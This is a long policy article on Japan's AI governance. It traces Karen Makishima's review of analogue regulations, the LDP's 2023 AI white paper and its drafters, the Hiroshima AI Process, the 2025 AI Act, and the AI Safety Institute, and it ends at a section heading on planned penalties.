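# Karen Makishima, the LDP's AI White Paper and Japanese AI Policy

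## Makishima's career and the review of analogue rules, 2021–2022

Karen Makishima is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the period since 1955. She has sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, since 2012, and was digital minister from 4 October 2021 to 10 August 2022. While she was minister, the government began a mass review of "analogue rules", which are legal requirements for paper, visual inspection, a person stationed on site or physical attendance that block the use of digital tools. Makishima presented the first plan for the review. Many of the rules hindered the use of cameras, drones and image recognition, so the review was relevant to AI well before Japan had an AI law.

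### Education and offices

Makishima comes from Yokosuka in Kanagawa prefecture, next to Tokyo. She earned a bachelor's degree and a doctorate in political science and public administration at International Christian University, and a master's in political management at George Washington University. In 2009 she ran in Kanagawa's 17th district and lost to Yosuke Kamiyama of the Democratic Party of Japan. She beat him there in 2012 and has held the seat since. Before joining the cabinet she served as a parliamentary vice-minister in the Cabinet Office and led the LDP's youth division.

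Prime Minister Fumio Kishida put Makishima in charge of digital affairs, administrative reform and regulatory reform, according to the profile accompanying Takenaka's interview *Japan's Digital Minister Makishima Karen* (Nippon.com, 2022). A speaker biography from WorldPride Amsterdam, a 2026 conference, also lists her as minister of state in charge of cybersecurity. That post is less certain because the 2022 profile does not mention it.

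As of late 2026, she still represents Kanagawa's 17th district. She is also deputy secretary-general of the cross-party parliamentary league on LGBTQ+ issues, serves on the LDP's project team on marriage equality, and works on security for the party.

### How the LDP makes digital policy

LDP governments take many of their policies from the party's own committees. The committee for digital policy is the Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (the Digital Society Headquarters), part of the party's Policy Research Council. It consults people outside politics and has written a proposal called "Digital Nippon" every year since 2010. According to the 2023 edition, *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３*, the headquarters set up five project teams for the first time, on disaster response, AI, web3 (blockchain-based internet services), digital skills and security. Each team wrote its own proposal.

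These papers do not bind the government. Party members take them to ministers, who may adopt, rework or ignore them. Makishima told Takenaka that she had been chief secretary of the headquarters under each of its names, and that she delivered the proposals every year to the responsible minister, the chief cabinet secretary and the prime minister. The 2020 edition called for a new government body to lead digitalisation. Yoshihide Suga, then chief cabinet secretary, accepted the idea and carried it out as prime minister. Parliament passed the laws in May 2021, and the Digital Agency opened that September. Makishima and her party both have an interest in claiming credit, but the order of events fits their account.

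The AI project team's white paper of April 2023 called for extending the review of analogue rules. The team dealt with foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Much of the Japanese debate about these models concerns the choice between soft law (non-binding guidelines and standards) and hard law (binding statutes and regulations). The analogue rules were mostly existing hard law, together with the notices and circulars in which ministries explain how to apply it.

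### A month-old agency and a council to push it

The Digital Agency leads the digitalisation of public administration. When Makishima took over, it was 33 days old and had about 600 staff, about 130 of them from private companies. Its first minister, Takuya Hirai, had left office with the Suga cabinet.

The agency built shared systems for central and local government, but it had little control over other ministries. The internal affairs ministry was responsible even for the My Number card, Japan's digital identity card, and the health ministry handled the card readers in hospitals. The agency could issue a formal recommendation to a ministry that lagged behind. Makishima told Takenaka in June 2022 that it had never done so, though she thought just having the power sent a message.

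Ministries control the analogue rules they enforce, so an agency in this position could hardly rewrite them alone. In November 2021 the government therefore set up the Digital Extraordinary Administrative Advisory Committee, chaired by Kishida. Makishima and the chief cabinet secretary were vice-chairs, and the members included other ministers, business leaders, academics and the mayor of Fukuoka. In December the committee adopted five "digital principles". The most important one for analogue rules was that procedures should be digital from end to end and automated where possible.

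Earlier regulatory reform had gone case by case, usually after a company or trade association complained. In her slides for the council's March meeting, *デジタル原則を踏まえた規制の横断的な見直しの進捗と課題について* (2022), Makishima objected that a few dozen cases a year would take too long. The council would instead check more than 40,000 laws, notices and circulars, sort the analogue rules into types, and change the rules of each type together within three years.

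Her economic argument for this was weaker than her argument about labour. Makishima's *デジタル原則に照らした規制の一括見直しプラン(案)について* (2022), the slides for the June meeting, showed that real GDP grew 9.5% in Japan, 24.1% in Britain and 39.9% in the United States between 2000 and 2020. She named slow digitalisation as one of the biggest causes, but these figures are for total GDP, and the American population grew considerably over those years while Japan's hardly grew. The same slides included a projection that Japan's population would fall from 126 million in 2019 to 102 million in 2050. With a shrinking workforce, a camera that saves an inspector a journey is useful even if it doesn't raise GDP.

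### One rule through the process

For example, Japanese safety law requires the main contractor on a building site to patrol it at least once every working day, because workers from several firms share the site and can endanger one another. Cameras could do some of the patrolling, but the law was written on the assumption that a person would walk round.

The council's secretariat first searched about 10,000 laws and ordinances for wording of this kind. It used seven types: visual inspection (which included the patrol), on-site audit, periodic inspection, a stationed or dedicated person, in-person training, the posting of paper notices, and documents that people can read only by visiting an office.

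The secretariat and the ministry in charge then agreed how far technology could replace the person. For visual rules there were three phases:

- In Phase 1, a person has to look.
- In Phase 2, cameras, drones or sensors may gather the information, but a person still judges it.
- In Phase 3, software such as AI image recognition may make the judgement as well.

In Makishima's slides, the site patrol moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2, so that contractors could watch through fixed or mobile cameras. River and dam inspections, which managers had to carry out basically by eye, were given a Phase 3 target, using drones, underwater robots and image analysis. Some rules, such as those requiring checks of poultry meat by touch or surprise audits of transport companies, stayed in Phase 1 because no device could collect the information the inspector needed.

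Setting a target phase for a rule did not change the law. For rules that needed technical trials, the target held only if the trials showed that the technology worked. The council's review plan, *デジタル原則に照らした規制の一括見直しプラン* (2022), gave ministries until the end of September 2022 to submit draft timetables. The council would publish the final timetable by the end of December, and the changes were due between July 2022 and June 2025.

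The council also expected resistance and answered it in the plan. It argued that people in the field tend to prefer existing methods, and that they point to what a camera misses while overlooking what human inspectors miss. Trials should therefore measure how well each method serves the purpose of the rule. This standard is fair, but it works only if someone also measures the inspectors' errors.

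### What Makishima began, inherited and left

The council met for half an hour on 3 June 2022 and considered the plan. By then the secretariat had listed 5,354 provisions and agreed a direction for 3,895 of them. Provisions requiring a stationed or dedicated person were the hardest to settle, with agreement on only 260 of 894. According to the Digital Agency's minutes, *第４回 デジタル臨時行政調査会 議事録等* (2022), Makishima told the members that the result was a start and not the goal. She added that a German minister had told her Germany checked only new laws in this way because it had thought there were too many existing laws to attempt.

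The members praised the speed but raised doubts that proved justified. Tomoko Namba, chair of the internet company DeNA, warned that a reformed law would mean nothing if town hall clerks still told people to bring their papers to the counter. The entrepreneur Akemi Tsunakawa found the descriptions too abstract for start-ups to see where their technology might fit.

Makishima inherited much of this work. Suga and Hirai had created the Digital Agency, and in December 2020 the Suga cabinet had approved a plan that proposed removing analogue rules. Individual ministries had discussed using drones for inspections even earlier. As chief secretary of the party headquarters, Makishima had also called for this kind of regulatory reform in the 2021 "Digital Nippon" proposal, which she wrote with Fumiaki Kobayashi, later her vice-minister. She told Takenaka that the new element was the method of grouping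 rules and moving them through phases, which she credited to the Kishida government. The dates support her account, since the council was set up a month after Hirai left office.

Taro Kono, who had been her predecessor as minister for regulatory reform, succeeded her as digital minister on 10 August 2022. He and later ministers were responsible for most of the legal changes. The Digital Agency's *デジタル原則を踏まえたアナログ規制の見直しに係る工程表のフォローアップ（令和６年度６月見直し期限）* (2024) records that the rule-by-rule timetable came out on 21 December 2022. An omnibus law followed in 2023. The June 2022 plan had only called for considering online alternatives to submitting data on floppy disks, but the review grew to cover 2,095 provisions on such media.

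### Results and criticism

The LDP wrote in *Digital Nippon 2023* that about 10,000 analogue provisions would be gone within the 2024 fiscal year. The Digital Agency's *Review of analog regulations Status Dashboard* gives the same round number for the provisions under review. The agency's *アナログ規制見直しの取組状況（法令・告示通達合計）* (2025) has one table of 9,671 provisions and another of 12,205, which includes notices and circulars. The agency judged that 4,043 of the 12,205 needed no change. The party's figure is therefore a fair count of the provisions the government examined, but it overstates how many were removed.

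The table below sets Makishima's figures beside the agency's later ones. The 2025 columns also cover notices and circulars, so the totals measure different things.

| Type of rule | Listed, June 2022 | Direction agreed, June 2022 | Needing change, September 2025 | Completed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 1,688 | 1,617 | 1,998 | 1,976 |
| On-site audit | 63 | 59 | 141 | 141 |
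| Periodic inspection | 947 | 877 | 1,173 | 1,162 |
| Stationed or dedicated person | 894 | 260 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| In-person training | 136 | 91 | 597 | 585 |
| Posting of paper notices | 616 | 339 | 865 | 780 |
| Reading documents at an office | 1,010 | 652 | 1,291 | 1,280 |
| Floppy disks and similar media | – | – | 1,034 | 1,034 |
| Other business requests | – | – | 43 | 39 |
| Total | 5,354 | 3,895 | 8,162 | 8,017 |

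That is 98% of the work, three months after the reform period ended. It is a strong result for a programme that cut across every ministry, but "completed" covers a wide range of outcomes. One entry in the Digital Agency's 2024 follow-up concerns a police rule on drones near important facilities. The timetable had called for a new or amended notice, but the entry records the rule as finished automatically, because the agency and the transport ministry had agreed to close a parallel aviation rule without issuing one. The 98% is therefore not a count of rewritten laws, though a single entry cannot show how common such cases were.

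The Digital Agency's *アナログ規制見直しに関する取組の進捗状況等について* (2025), a progress report from that December, lists remote patrols of building sites among the techniques that the review had allowed or confirmed as lawful. It also notes that smaller construction firms had made little use of such technology.

The agency has also screened every government bill since autumn 2022 for new analogue rules. Makishima's plan had proposed starting this screening as a trial with the bills of 2024. In the ordinary session of 2025, the agency found 140 relevant provisions in 27 of 59 bills and confirmed that digital methods would be possible for 136 of them. The other four concerned inspections where the target might hide or destroy evidence.

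Local government is far behind. According to the agency's survey, 10 of 1,788 local authorities had finished reviewing their own rules by the end of March 2025 and 404 had started, while 1,040 had no firm plans. The national government cannot force them to change their ordinances, but it has offered staff visits and a search tool. It is also testing prompts for using a general-purpose AI chatbot to classify a clause, find the national law behind it and suggest a revision for officials to check.

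The Digital Agency's *第９回 デジタル関係制度改革検討会 議事録等* (2025) records the sharpest criticism, made at an expert meeting on 3 December 2025. Masakazu Masujima, a lawyer on the panel, said people in the field had told him that the permitted technology was sometimes too imprecise, so they ended up doing the job by hand anyway. He asked whether such experience fed back into the review. The agency had tested technology before recommending it, in 32 trial projects funded with about 4.5 billion yen, but a trial cannot establish how a device performs in daily use. Another member, Keiko Ogawa, wanted figures the public could understand, such as labour costs saved. The official in charge, surnamed Kawano, agreed that such figures mattered but said the effects were hard to separate from those of other measures, such as the My Number card.

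When presenting the report, Kawano had already conceded that changing 98% of the rules would bring few benefits unless the people who worked under them heard about it. The Digital Agency asked ministries in May 2025 to tell local authorities and industries what had changed, and repeated the request in *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026). Its featured example there was a digital service for surveying farm fields, which the company LAND INSIGHT developed with the city of Minamisoma. By June 2026, 120 of Japan's more than 1,700 municipalities had tried or adopted the service. The agency's *Efforts to review analog regulations* lists a further follow-up in August 2026, and on 28 September the agency stopped updating its public dashboard of the national review.

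## The LDP's 2023 AI white paper and who wrote it

In April 2023 the LDP's AI project team published a white paper that called for a new national AI strategy. Masaaki Taira chaired the team, and four lawyers and a consultant from outside parliament helped write the text. Makishima was then secretary-general of the team's parent body, the Digital Society Headquarters, but she was neither an officer of the team nor one of the outside drafters. A year later the party was calling the paper the start of Japan's AI policy, a claim that government records only partly support.

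### Seven hearings in seven weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The LDP's list of the team's officers is dated 25 January 2023. The team held its first hearing on 3 February and six more before the end of March.

| Date (2023) | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; Hiroyuki Sanbe, lawyer |
| 17 February | A strategy for Japan | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo; Kazuto Ataka, Keio University and Z Holdings |
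| 22 February | Regulation | A trade association for AI contract-review software; Digital Agency |
| 3 March | Progress, problems and risks | Joichi Ito, Chiba Institute of Technology; Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence |
| 14 March | Data and computing power | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Toru Nishikawa, Preferred Networks |
| 17 March | ChatGPT; personal AI | Microsoft Japan; Koiti Hasida, University of Tokyo |
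| 23 March | World trends | Ren Ito, Stability AI |

Most of the speakers from outside government built, sold or researched AI. No trade union, consumer group, schoolteacher or artist spoke, although the team later made recommendations on jobs, schools and copyright. The white paper opens with quotations from three of the speakers. Matsuo expected effects on almost all white-collar work, and Kitano compared what was happening to the invention of the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet.

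The team thanked a five-member working group for a great deal of help with sorting out the issues and writing the paper. The members were Sanbe, Atsushi Okada, Keiji Tonomura and Masaharu Koyano, all lawyers, and Takuya Kudo of the consultancy McKinsey. In Sanbe's notice *AI White Paper* (2023), his law firm listed him as an author and wrote that the draft included his group's recommendations. A law firm has reason to advertise such work, but the team also credited the group with helping to write the paper. How the lawyers and the politicians divided the writing is unclear.

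The draft, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), is dated 30 March. It is marked "strictly confidential", though Sanbe's firm was linking to a published copy the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to the team on 10 April, according to the meeting list in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024). The final version is nearly identical to the draft, so his visit changed little in the text. In one of the few changes, the team replaced "language bias" with "data bias" and asked for more data about Japan in AI training instead of Japanese-language data, which made the request broad enough to cover images.

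The final version is dated 13 April in the file name of the LDP's slide summary, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023). Taira's team handed the white paper to Prime Minister Kishida on 9 May, according to a party news item that nishio reposted in *AI web3 White Paper*. A week later, the headquarters republished the white paper as an annex to *Digital Nippon 2023*.

### Makishima's part

The headquarters' officer list of 16 February, at the back of *Digital Nippon 2023*, names Takuya Hirai as head, Taira as one of three acting heads and Makishima as secretary-general. The AI project team's list, also at the back, has 14 officers, including Taira, Keitaro Ohno as secretary-general and Akihisa Shiozaki as head of the secretariat. Makishima was not an officer of the team, though Ohno held the same title there as she did in the headquarters.

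She chaired a different team, on digital security. Ohno, Junichi Kanda, Shojiro Hiranuma and Susumu Yamaguchi were officers of both teams. She could therefore have followed the AI team's work closely, but that would not make her an author of its paper.

Makishima's documented connection to the AI white paper is that she was secretary-general of the LDP's digital policy body, which published it as part of *Digital Nippon 2023*. The white paper and the officer lists don't show that she drafted it, spoke at a hearing or promoted the result. The record of the hearings names only the invited speakers, so she may have attended. The paper is evidence of what the digital policy body wanted in 2023, but not of her personal views on AI.

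### A new strategy and a central policy body

The government had published an AI strategy in 2019 and updated it every year until 2022, but for 2023 it planned only a chapter on AI in a general innovation strategy. The team thought this was far too little after ChatGPT's release, and asked for a new national strategy on a scale that would give Japan an edge over other countries. The team also wanted the government to name a central body for AI policy, give it more staff and bring in experts from business and abroad.

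To show that Japan was behind, the team cited a digital competitiveness ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, which placed Japan 29th of 63 countries and last on measures such as the use of data. IMD had published the ranking two months before ChatGPT came out, and it measures digitalisation in general, so it is weak evidence of how Japan stood in generative AI. The team also cited more relevant figures. About 21% of Japanese companies had introduced AI, compared with 44% of American ones. At CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, authors in China accounted for 45% of the previous year's papers, authors in the United States for 21% and authors in Japan for 1.5%.

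The team then compared what governments were spending:

- The United States had announced in January 2023 that it would put $2.6 billion (about 340 billion yen) into a platform offering computing power and data for AI.
- Britain had announced in March that it would invest £900 million (about 145 billion yen) in supercomputers, partly with a British language model in mind.
- India planned three AI research centres and one of the world's largest datasets.

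The LDP's English slides, *The AI White Paper* (2023), shorten the item on Britain to an investment in developing language models. The Japanese text is more accurate, since the money was for computers that could serve many purposes.

### Models, data and computing power

In the second chapter, the team acknowledged that many of the experts it consulted agreed Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model in the short term with domestic resources alone. The team therefore recommended that companies and researchers build products on foreign models and learn from doing so, and that the government keep funding basic research so that Japan would have the skills to build its own models later.

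This was a sensible hedge, but the team did not say how to split the money. The team also named image recognition as a field where Japanese companies were still strong. That seems to conflict with the 1.5% share at a computer vision conference, though a country can make good products and publish few papers.

The team worried that foreign models contained too little information about Japan. It gave the example of image generators, which had trouble producing the Japanese scenes that users had in mind. It reasoned that the whole economy would suffer if AI worked worse on Japanese subjects. It wanted ministries and local authorities to archive public data in a form that developers could use, and the government to supply data about Japan to model developers at home and abroad. Helping foreign companies follows from the admission that Japan would be relying on their models for some time, even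 if it might look like giving away an advantage.

The team concluded that the state should expand the country's computing capacity and share it between companies and researchers. Research had found that the performance of foundation models improved sharply once developers used between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations to train them. Few organisations could afford that much computing. A single training run could take months, and a good model needed several attempts. The team took as its example the AI Bridging Cloud, a public system for AI research at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It also asked for more support for advanced chip design.

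### AI in government and business

The team wanted pilot projects in the civil service that would show results quickly. Officials could use foundation models to draft ministers' answers to parliamentary questions, help draft laws, analyse statistics, write minutes, check applications for missing items and answer questions from the public. The team also proposed guidelines for these uses and a support team to help ministries introduce AI. It argued that if the state took the risk of being an early customer, local authorities and companies would find it easier to follow.

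An annex lists uses of AI by foreign governments. Denmark, for instance, applied machine learning to company tax returns to flag likely errors and fraud, and Chicago was trying to improve the timing of its traffic lights. The team gave no sources for these cases and did not report whether the projects worked.

The team also wanted to make it easier for cities to test AI. Japan's special zones for "super cities" required plans covering roughly five fields, such as transport and medical care, and applicants had to name in advance the rules they wanted changed. The team thought that one or two fields should be enough, and that cities should be able to ask for rule changes as the technology developed.

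The chapter on business is thinner. The team asked for an urgent study of how foundation models would affect each industry, for help with retraining, and for help moving small companies to cloud computing faster. It also recommended that larger companies and public bodies appoint a chief digital officer responsible for AI and data. The chapter relies on a 2018 Boston Consulting Group survey to show that Japanese companies lagged behind, and the survey was already old when the team cited it.

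### The case for studying binding rules

The chapter on regulation is the most important for later policy. Since 2019, when a government council adopted principles for "human-centric" AI, Japan had relied on soft law. It had no binding rules for AI in general, only statutes for particular fields such as medicine and transport. The team thought foundation models were spreading so fast that the assumptions behind this approach no longer held.

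Other governments were moving towards hard law. The EU was drafting a law that sorted uses of AI into four risk levels, US lawmakers from both parties were working on bills, and China already had rules in force. The team also believed that the US and the EU were working towards compatible laws. AI products would increasingly cross borders, and the leading foundation models came mostly from American and European platforms. The team argued that if Japan deliberately chose a completely different system, the risks would eventually exceed the benefits. A wide gap could isolate the Japanese AI market.

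From this it concluded that the government should study measures, including legislation, in three areas:

- **Serious human rights violations.** The background section mentions crime, the exploitation of children and disabled people, state surveillance and invasions of privacy.
- **National security.** The dangers here include military use, cyberattacks, leaks of data and technology, and disinformation.
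- **Interference in democracy.** Examples are foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians, and floods of AI-written comments on draft laws.

The claim that different rules would isolate the Japanese market is weak. A Japanese company that sells AI in Europe has to follow European law whatever the law in Japan, and foreign companies can usually sell in a country with lighter rules without much trouble. Isolation would be more likely if other countries refused to recognise Japanese safety standards or to share data, but the team did not make that argument. The expected agreement between the United States and the EU was also doubtful. By April 2024 the party itself was saying that the EU had chosen a comprehensive law while the United States relied on voluntary commitments and existing statutes. Japan therefore had no single Western model to match.

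The recommendation was also modest. The team asked for study and proposed no specific duties for developers, such as testing their models or reporting accidents. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it warned that statutes alone could not keep up with AI and that the government should combine them with guidelines and standards. It also called for loosening some rules, through quicker regulatory trials for new businesses and an extension of the analogue-rules review. The team was therefore open to hard law for grave harms but still preferred soft law for everything else.

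In the 2023 white paper, the team did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of an advanced AI system. The dangers it described came from people misusing AI, or from errors and bias in the models' output. The LDP mentioned loss of control in its 2024 white paper.

### What became of two recommendations

The proposal for a central policy body was soon followed by the government's new AI Strategy Team, which first met on 24 April 2023, 11 days after the date on the final summary. The AI Strategy Team's minutes (2023) record a 25-minute meeting under Hideki Murai, an adviser to the prime minister, with officials from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and several ministries. They discussed precautions for using ChatGPT, possible uses in each ministry and preparations for the G7. By 11 May the Cabinet Office was briefing Taira's project team on a second body, the AI Strategy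 Council, made up of outside experts.

Together the two bodies did much of what the white paper had asked for. One coordinated the ministries, and the other brought in people from universities and business. But in December 2023 the LDP complained in *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), an urgent proposal on AI safety, that the members of the government's AI teams were doing this work alongside their regular jobs. The party asked for full-time staff, and in April 2024 it was still asking for a stronger secretariat.

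The AI Strategy Council's membership is the best evidence of a link to the white paper. The council's *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a paper on the main issues in AI dated 26 May, lists eight members. Kitano and the council's chair, Matsuo, had spoken at the LDP's hearings, and Okada had helped draft the white paper. The government might well have picked Matsuo and Kitano anyway, given their standing in the field. Okada's appointment is stronger evidence, though he too was a specialist whom officials could have found without the party's help.

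The white paper's influence on the school guidelines is harder to trace. The white paper noted that Japan had no settled policy on pupils using language models, which could give them new ways to learn but could also write their essays in seconds. It called for guidelines soon, including on whether pupils could use such models at all, and for AI literacy to be included in the curriculum. In May the council listed generative AI in education among its concerns, and by December the party listed guidelines for primary and secondary schools among the government's achievements. The white paper came first and may have helped, but schools had an obvious reason to want guidance as soon as pupils could use ChatGPT for homework.

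### Did the paper start Japan's AI policy?

The LDP made stronger claims about the white paper over time. In December 2023 it wrote that the white paper, among other things, had prompted the government to speed up its work on AI, and gave the two new government bodies and the Hiroshima AI Process as examples. Four months later, the party's 2024 white paper called the 2023 paper the start of everything and the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI. It also claimed that most of the recommendations had become reality, though a diagram in the same document describes most of them as realised or under way.

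The 2023 paper describes four years of earlier government AI strategies, which contradicts the idea of a Big Bang. The council did not treat the white paper as a starting point either. An English summary of its May paper, the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* (the same body under a different translation of its name), presents the work as building on the 2022 strategy and the 2019 principles. It gives rapid technical change and the G7 as the reasons for a fresh look and does not mention the LDP paper. The omission proves little, since a government council has no need to credit a party document. But The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, citing the Yomiuri Shimbun, also pointed to another cause, reporting that the government created the team to deal with the spread of ChatGPT.

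Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2023, so the government would probably have had to take a position on AI that spring even without the white paper. The party's milder claim of December 2023 is therefore more believable. The white paper did influence the speed and shape of the response, because it gave ministers a ready list of proposals when they needed one, and three people involved in making it later joined the government's council.

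The influence was weakest on regulation. At the council's first meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, one participant wanted to handle the risks through soft law as far as possible. In its May summary, the council similarly recommended that developers, providers and users first assess the risks themselves, and that the government apply existing laws to problems that had already appeared. The government should consider new measures only where those laws might not be enough, taking into account what other countries were doing. In April 2024 the party was still asking the government to create a minimal legal framework for the riskiest models.

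## From the Hiroshima AI Process to Japan's AI law, 2023–2026

The LDP's 2023 AI White Paper recommended that the government study binding rules for the gravest dangers of AI. Over the next two years Japan led the G7 in writing voluntary rules, and in May 2025 parliament passed an AI law without penalties. By November 2026 the government was preparing to amend that law to impose safety duties on providers of highly capable AI and penalise those that ignored its orders.

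### How the Hiroshima AI Process works

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. By the end of the year, the member countries had finished the main texts, which were guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Neither text is legally binding.

In February 2025, the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme to encourage companies to follow the code. Each company answers 39 questions in seven sections, covering matters such as how it identifies risks, how it keeps its systems secure and who inside the organisation is responsible for AI. The OECD publishes the answers on its website. Each company decides how much to disclose, and can mark a question "not applicable" or write that it is still working on the matter.

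A company that does not report faces no penalty and only misses the publicity, which Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo thought could be an incentive in itself. Ema's laboratory led the writing of a handbook for the scheme. At a November 2025 event described in *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, from the university's Tokyo College, she said that publishing a report did not create trust straight away but was one of the conditions for earning it.

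The first reports came out on 22 April 2025, from 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese companies. By December the number had risen to 24, according to One Asia Lawyers' newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic take part, and Japan has more participants than any other country.

At the event, Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC said that NEC wanted an early say in the scheme because Japanese officials were so involved that it would probably match future Japanese policy. Naohiro Furukawa, who had been the only person handling AI governance at the technology company ABEJA since 2020, said that answering the questions had shown him things he had overlooked, but that he had struggled with terms such as "unreasonable risk". If companies interpret such terms differently, readers will have trouble comparing their reports.

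Countries outside the G7 can endorse the principles by joining the Friends Group, which Japan established in May 2024. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a speech given on Japan's behalf at a UN meeting, Onishi put the group's membership at about 70 countries and regions. The group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 March 2026. In her message to that meeting, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi (2026) traced Japan's role back to 2016, when she was communications minister and proposed that the G7 discuss principles for AI development.

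The Friends Group gives the process a wide reach, but endorsing principles requires little of a government. The number of companies that report and how much they disclose are better evidence of whether the process affects AI developers.

### From reporting duties to a law without them

While the G7 was building this voluntary scheme, the LDP considered binding rules at home. On 16 February 2024, a working group of volunteers from the AI project team presented an outline for a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI". The outline would have required businesses with advanced AI systems to notify the government and report to it.

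*Norms in New Technological Domains*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the party was worried less about dangers inside Japan than about criticism that Japan lacked adequate laws if advanced AI caused serious problems somewhere in the world.

In April 2024 the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) cautiously backed binding AI rules. It proposed that companies continue to assess and reduce their own risks with the help of government guidelines, and that the "minimum necessary" hard law apply only to models with extremely high risks. In May the government AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) also discussed how to treat high-risk developers.

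An expert body, the AI Policy Study Group, then began working on the question in July 2024. It met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies, and others, according to the official summary of its interim report. The group completed a draft of the report in December and published the final version on 4 February 2025. It proposed a central policy body, a national plan, guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, and a legal basis for asking companies for information, but no special rules for large models. Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) that the group wanted to limit regulation to matters that companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily.

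Hiroki Habuka explained the change in a CSIS paper, *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025). The study group believed that Japanese companies comply with rules so cautiously that new rules would have a large chilling effect. It also listed existing laws that covered many of the harms, including leaks of secrets, copyright infringement and cyberattacks.

The study group also opposed regulating models by their size or number of users, and preferred to look at the actual risk. Soon after the group finished its draft, the Chinese company DeepSeek strengthened this argument by releasing a powerful model that was small and cheap.

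Habuka also points to politics. Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024 and repealed the previous administration's AI order on his first day in office. In Europe, many people had begun to worry that the EU had regulated too much. In Japan, the LDP lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious laws harder to pass.

The changes abroad are the more convincing explanation. If the party wanted binding rules mainly to keep up with other countries, it lost much of its reason for them once the United States changed course. The lost majority is a weaker explanation, because committees in both houses later asked the government to consider stricter rules.

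### How the AI Act works

The cabinet sent the AI Act to parliament on 28 February 2025, and parliament passed it on 28 May. According to the Cabinet Office, part of the Act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September.

The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the bill cited surveys to show that Japan needed the law. Some found that only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. Others found that 77% of people in Japan thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules were enough to use it safely. The Act does much more about the low use of AI than about the demand for regulation.

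Most of the AI law's 28 articles concern the government's work. They create an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every minister and is headed by the prime minister, and require the government to adopt a basic plan for AI. It must also prepare guidelines in line with international norms. This brings the Hiroshima code into Japanese policy indirectly, but companies still have no legal duty to follow it.

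Article 7 requires businesses that develop, provide or use AI to try to use it actively and to cooperate with government policy. One Asia Lawyers note that the duty to cooperate has the stronger wording, but the Act has no penalty for breaching either duty. The Act also applies to foreign companies that do business with people in Japan, as the minister in charge told the lower house in April 2025.

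Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to supervision. The government must gather information about AI, analyse cases in which its improper use has violated people's rights, and give companies guidance or advice. If an image generator produced fake nude pictures of real people, for example, the government could ask the provider what had happened and advise it to change the service. If the provider refused, the government could not fine it under the Act, though according to press reports officials were considering naming companies in some cases. Other laws, including criminal law, would still apply.

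The day before the Act passed, the upper house's cabinet committee adopted a resolution with 20 requests to the government (2025). The first was to promote research on AI alignment, which the committee described as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. The request included no budget or deadline, and such resolutions do not bind the government.

Other requests in the resolution addressed weaknesses in the Act. The committee asked the government to find effective ways to deal with foreign companies and with companies that ignored its guidance. It also asked the government to consider regulation in proportion to the risk if existing laws and guidelines could not handle a new danger. Finally, the committee wanted companies to be able to use their Hiroshima reports to meet reporting duties under Japanese law, to avoid duplicate work.

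### Plans, guidelines and the AI Safety Institute

The headquarters adopted its guidelines on 19 December 2025. The guidelines advise companies to involve senior managers in monitoring AI, explain within reason where training data came from, prepare for breakdowns, and develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated content. Each company decides how to apply these recommendations.

The first basic plan followed on 23 December and aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026 in response to the rapid progress of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. This plan called for quicker use of Article 16 and constant review of the Act. On 10 July, parliament had also eased restrictions on using personal data to develop AI and added safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre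 News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

Japan announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States set up theirs. AISI evaluates the safety of AI models, but two years later it had only 30 staff. In an urgent proposal dated 19 December, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), the LDP's Digital Society Headquarters and its subcommittee on AI and web3 called for 60 staff, using the British institute as their benchmark.

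The party wanted developers around the world to commission AISI to test their most advanced models before release. AISI would at first rely on other public bodies and companies for some of the technical work. Every ministry would send it staff, and it would be able to pay experts more than civil servants earn. Developers would have little reason to submit their models unless the tests were good, so higher salaries may matter more than the number of posts.

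The same subcommittee published *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* on 19 May 2026. Much of it is about industry, including robots, chips and electricity for data centres. The party wrote that the time for arguing only about stronger or weaker regulation was ending. It proposed a "design of trust", in which the government would combine rules with technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and with better public understanding of AI.

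The party also wrote that its proposed comprehensive legal framework had come to fruition in the AI Act. This is only partly true. The Act created the strong central body the party had wanted but left out the reporting duties in the February 2024 outline.

### The plan to add penalties

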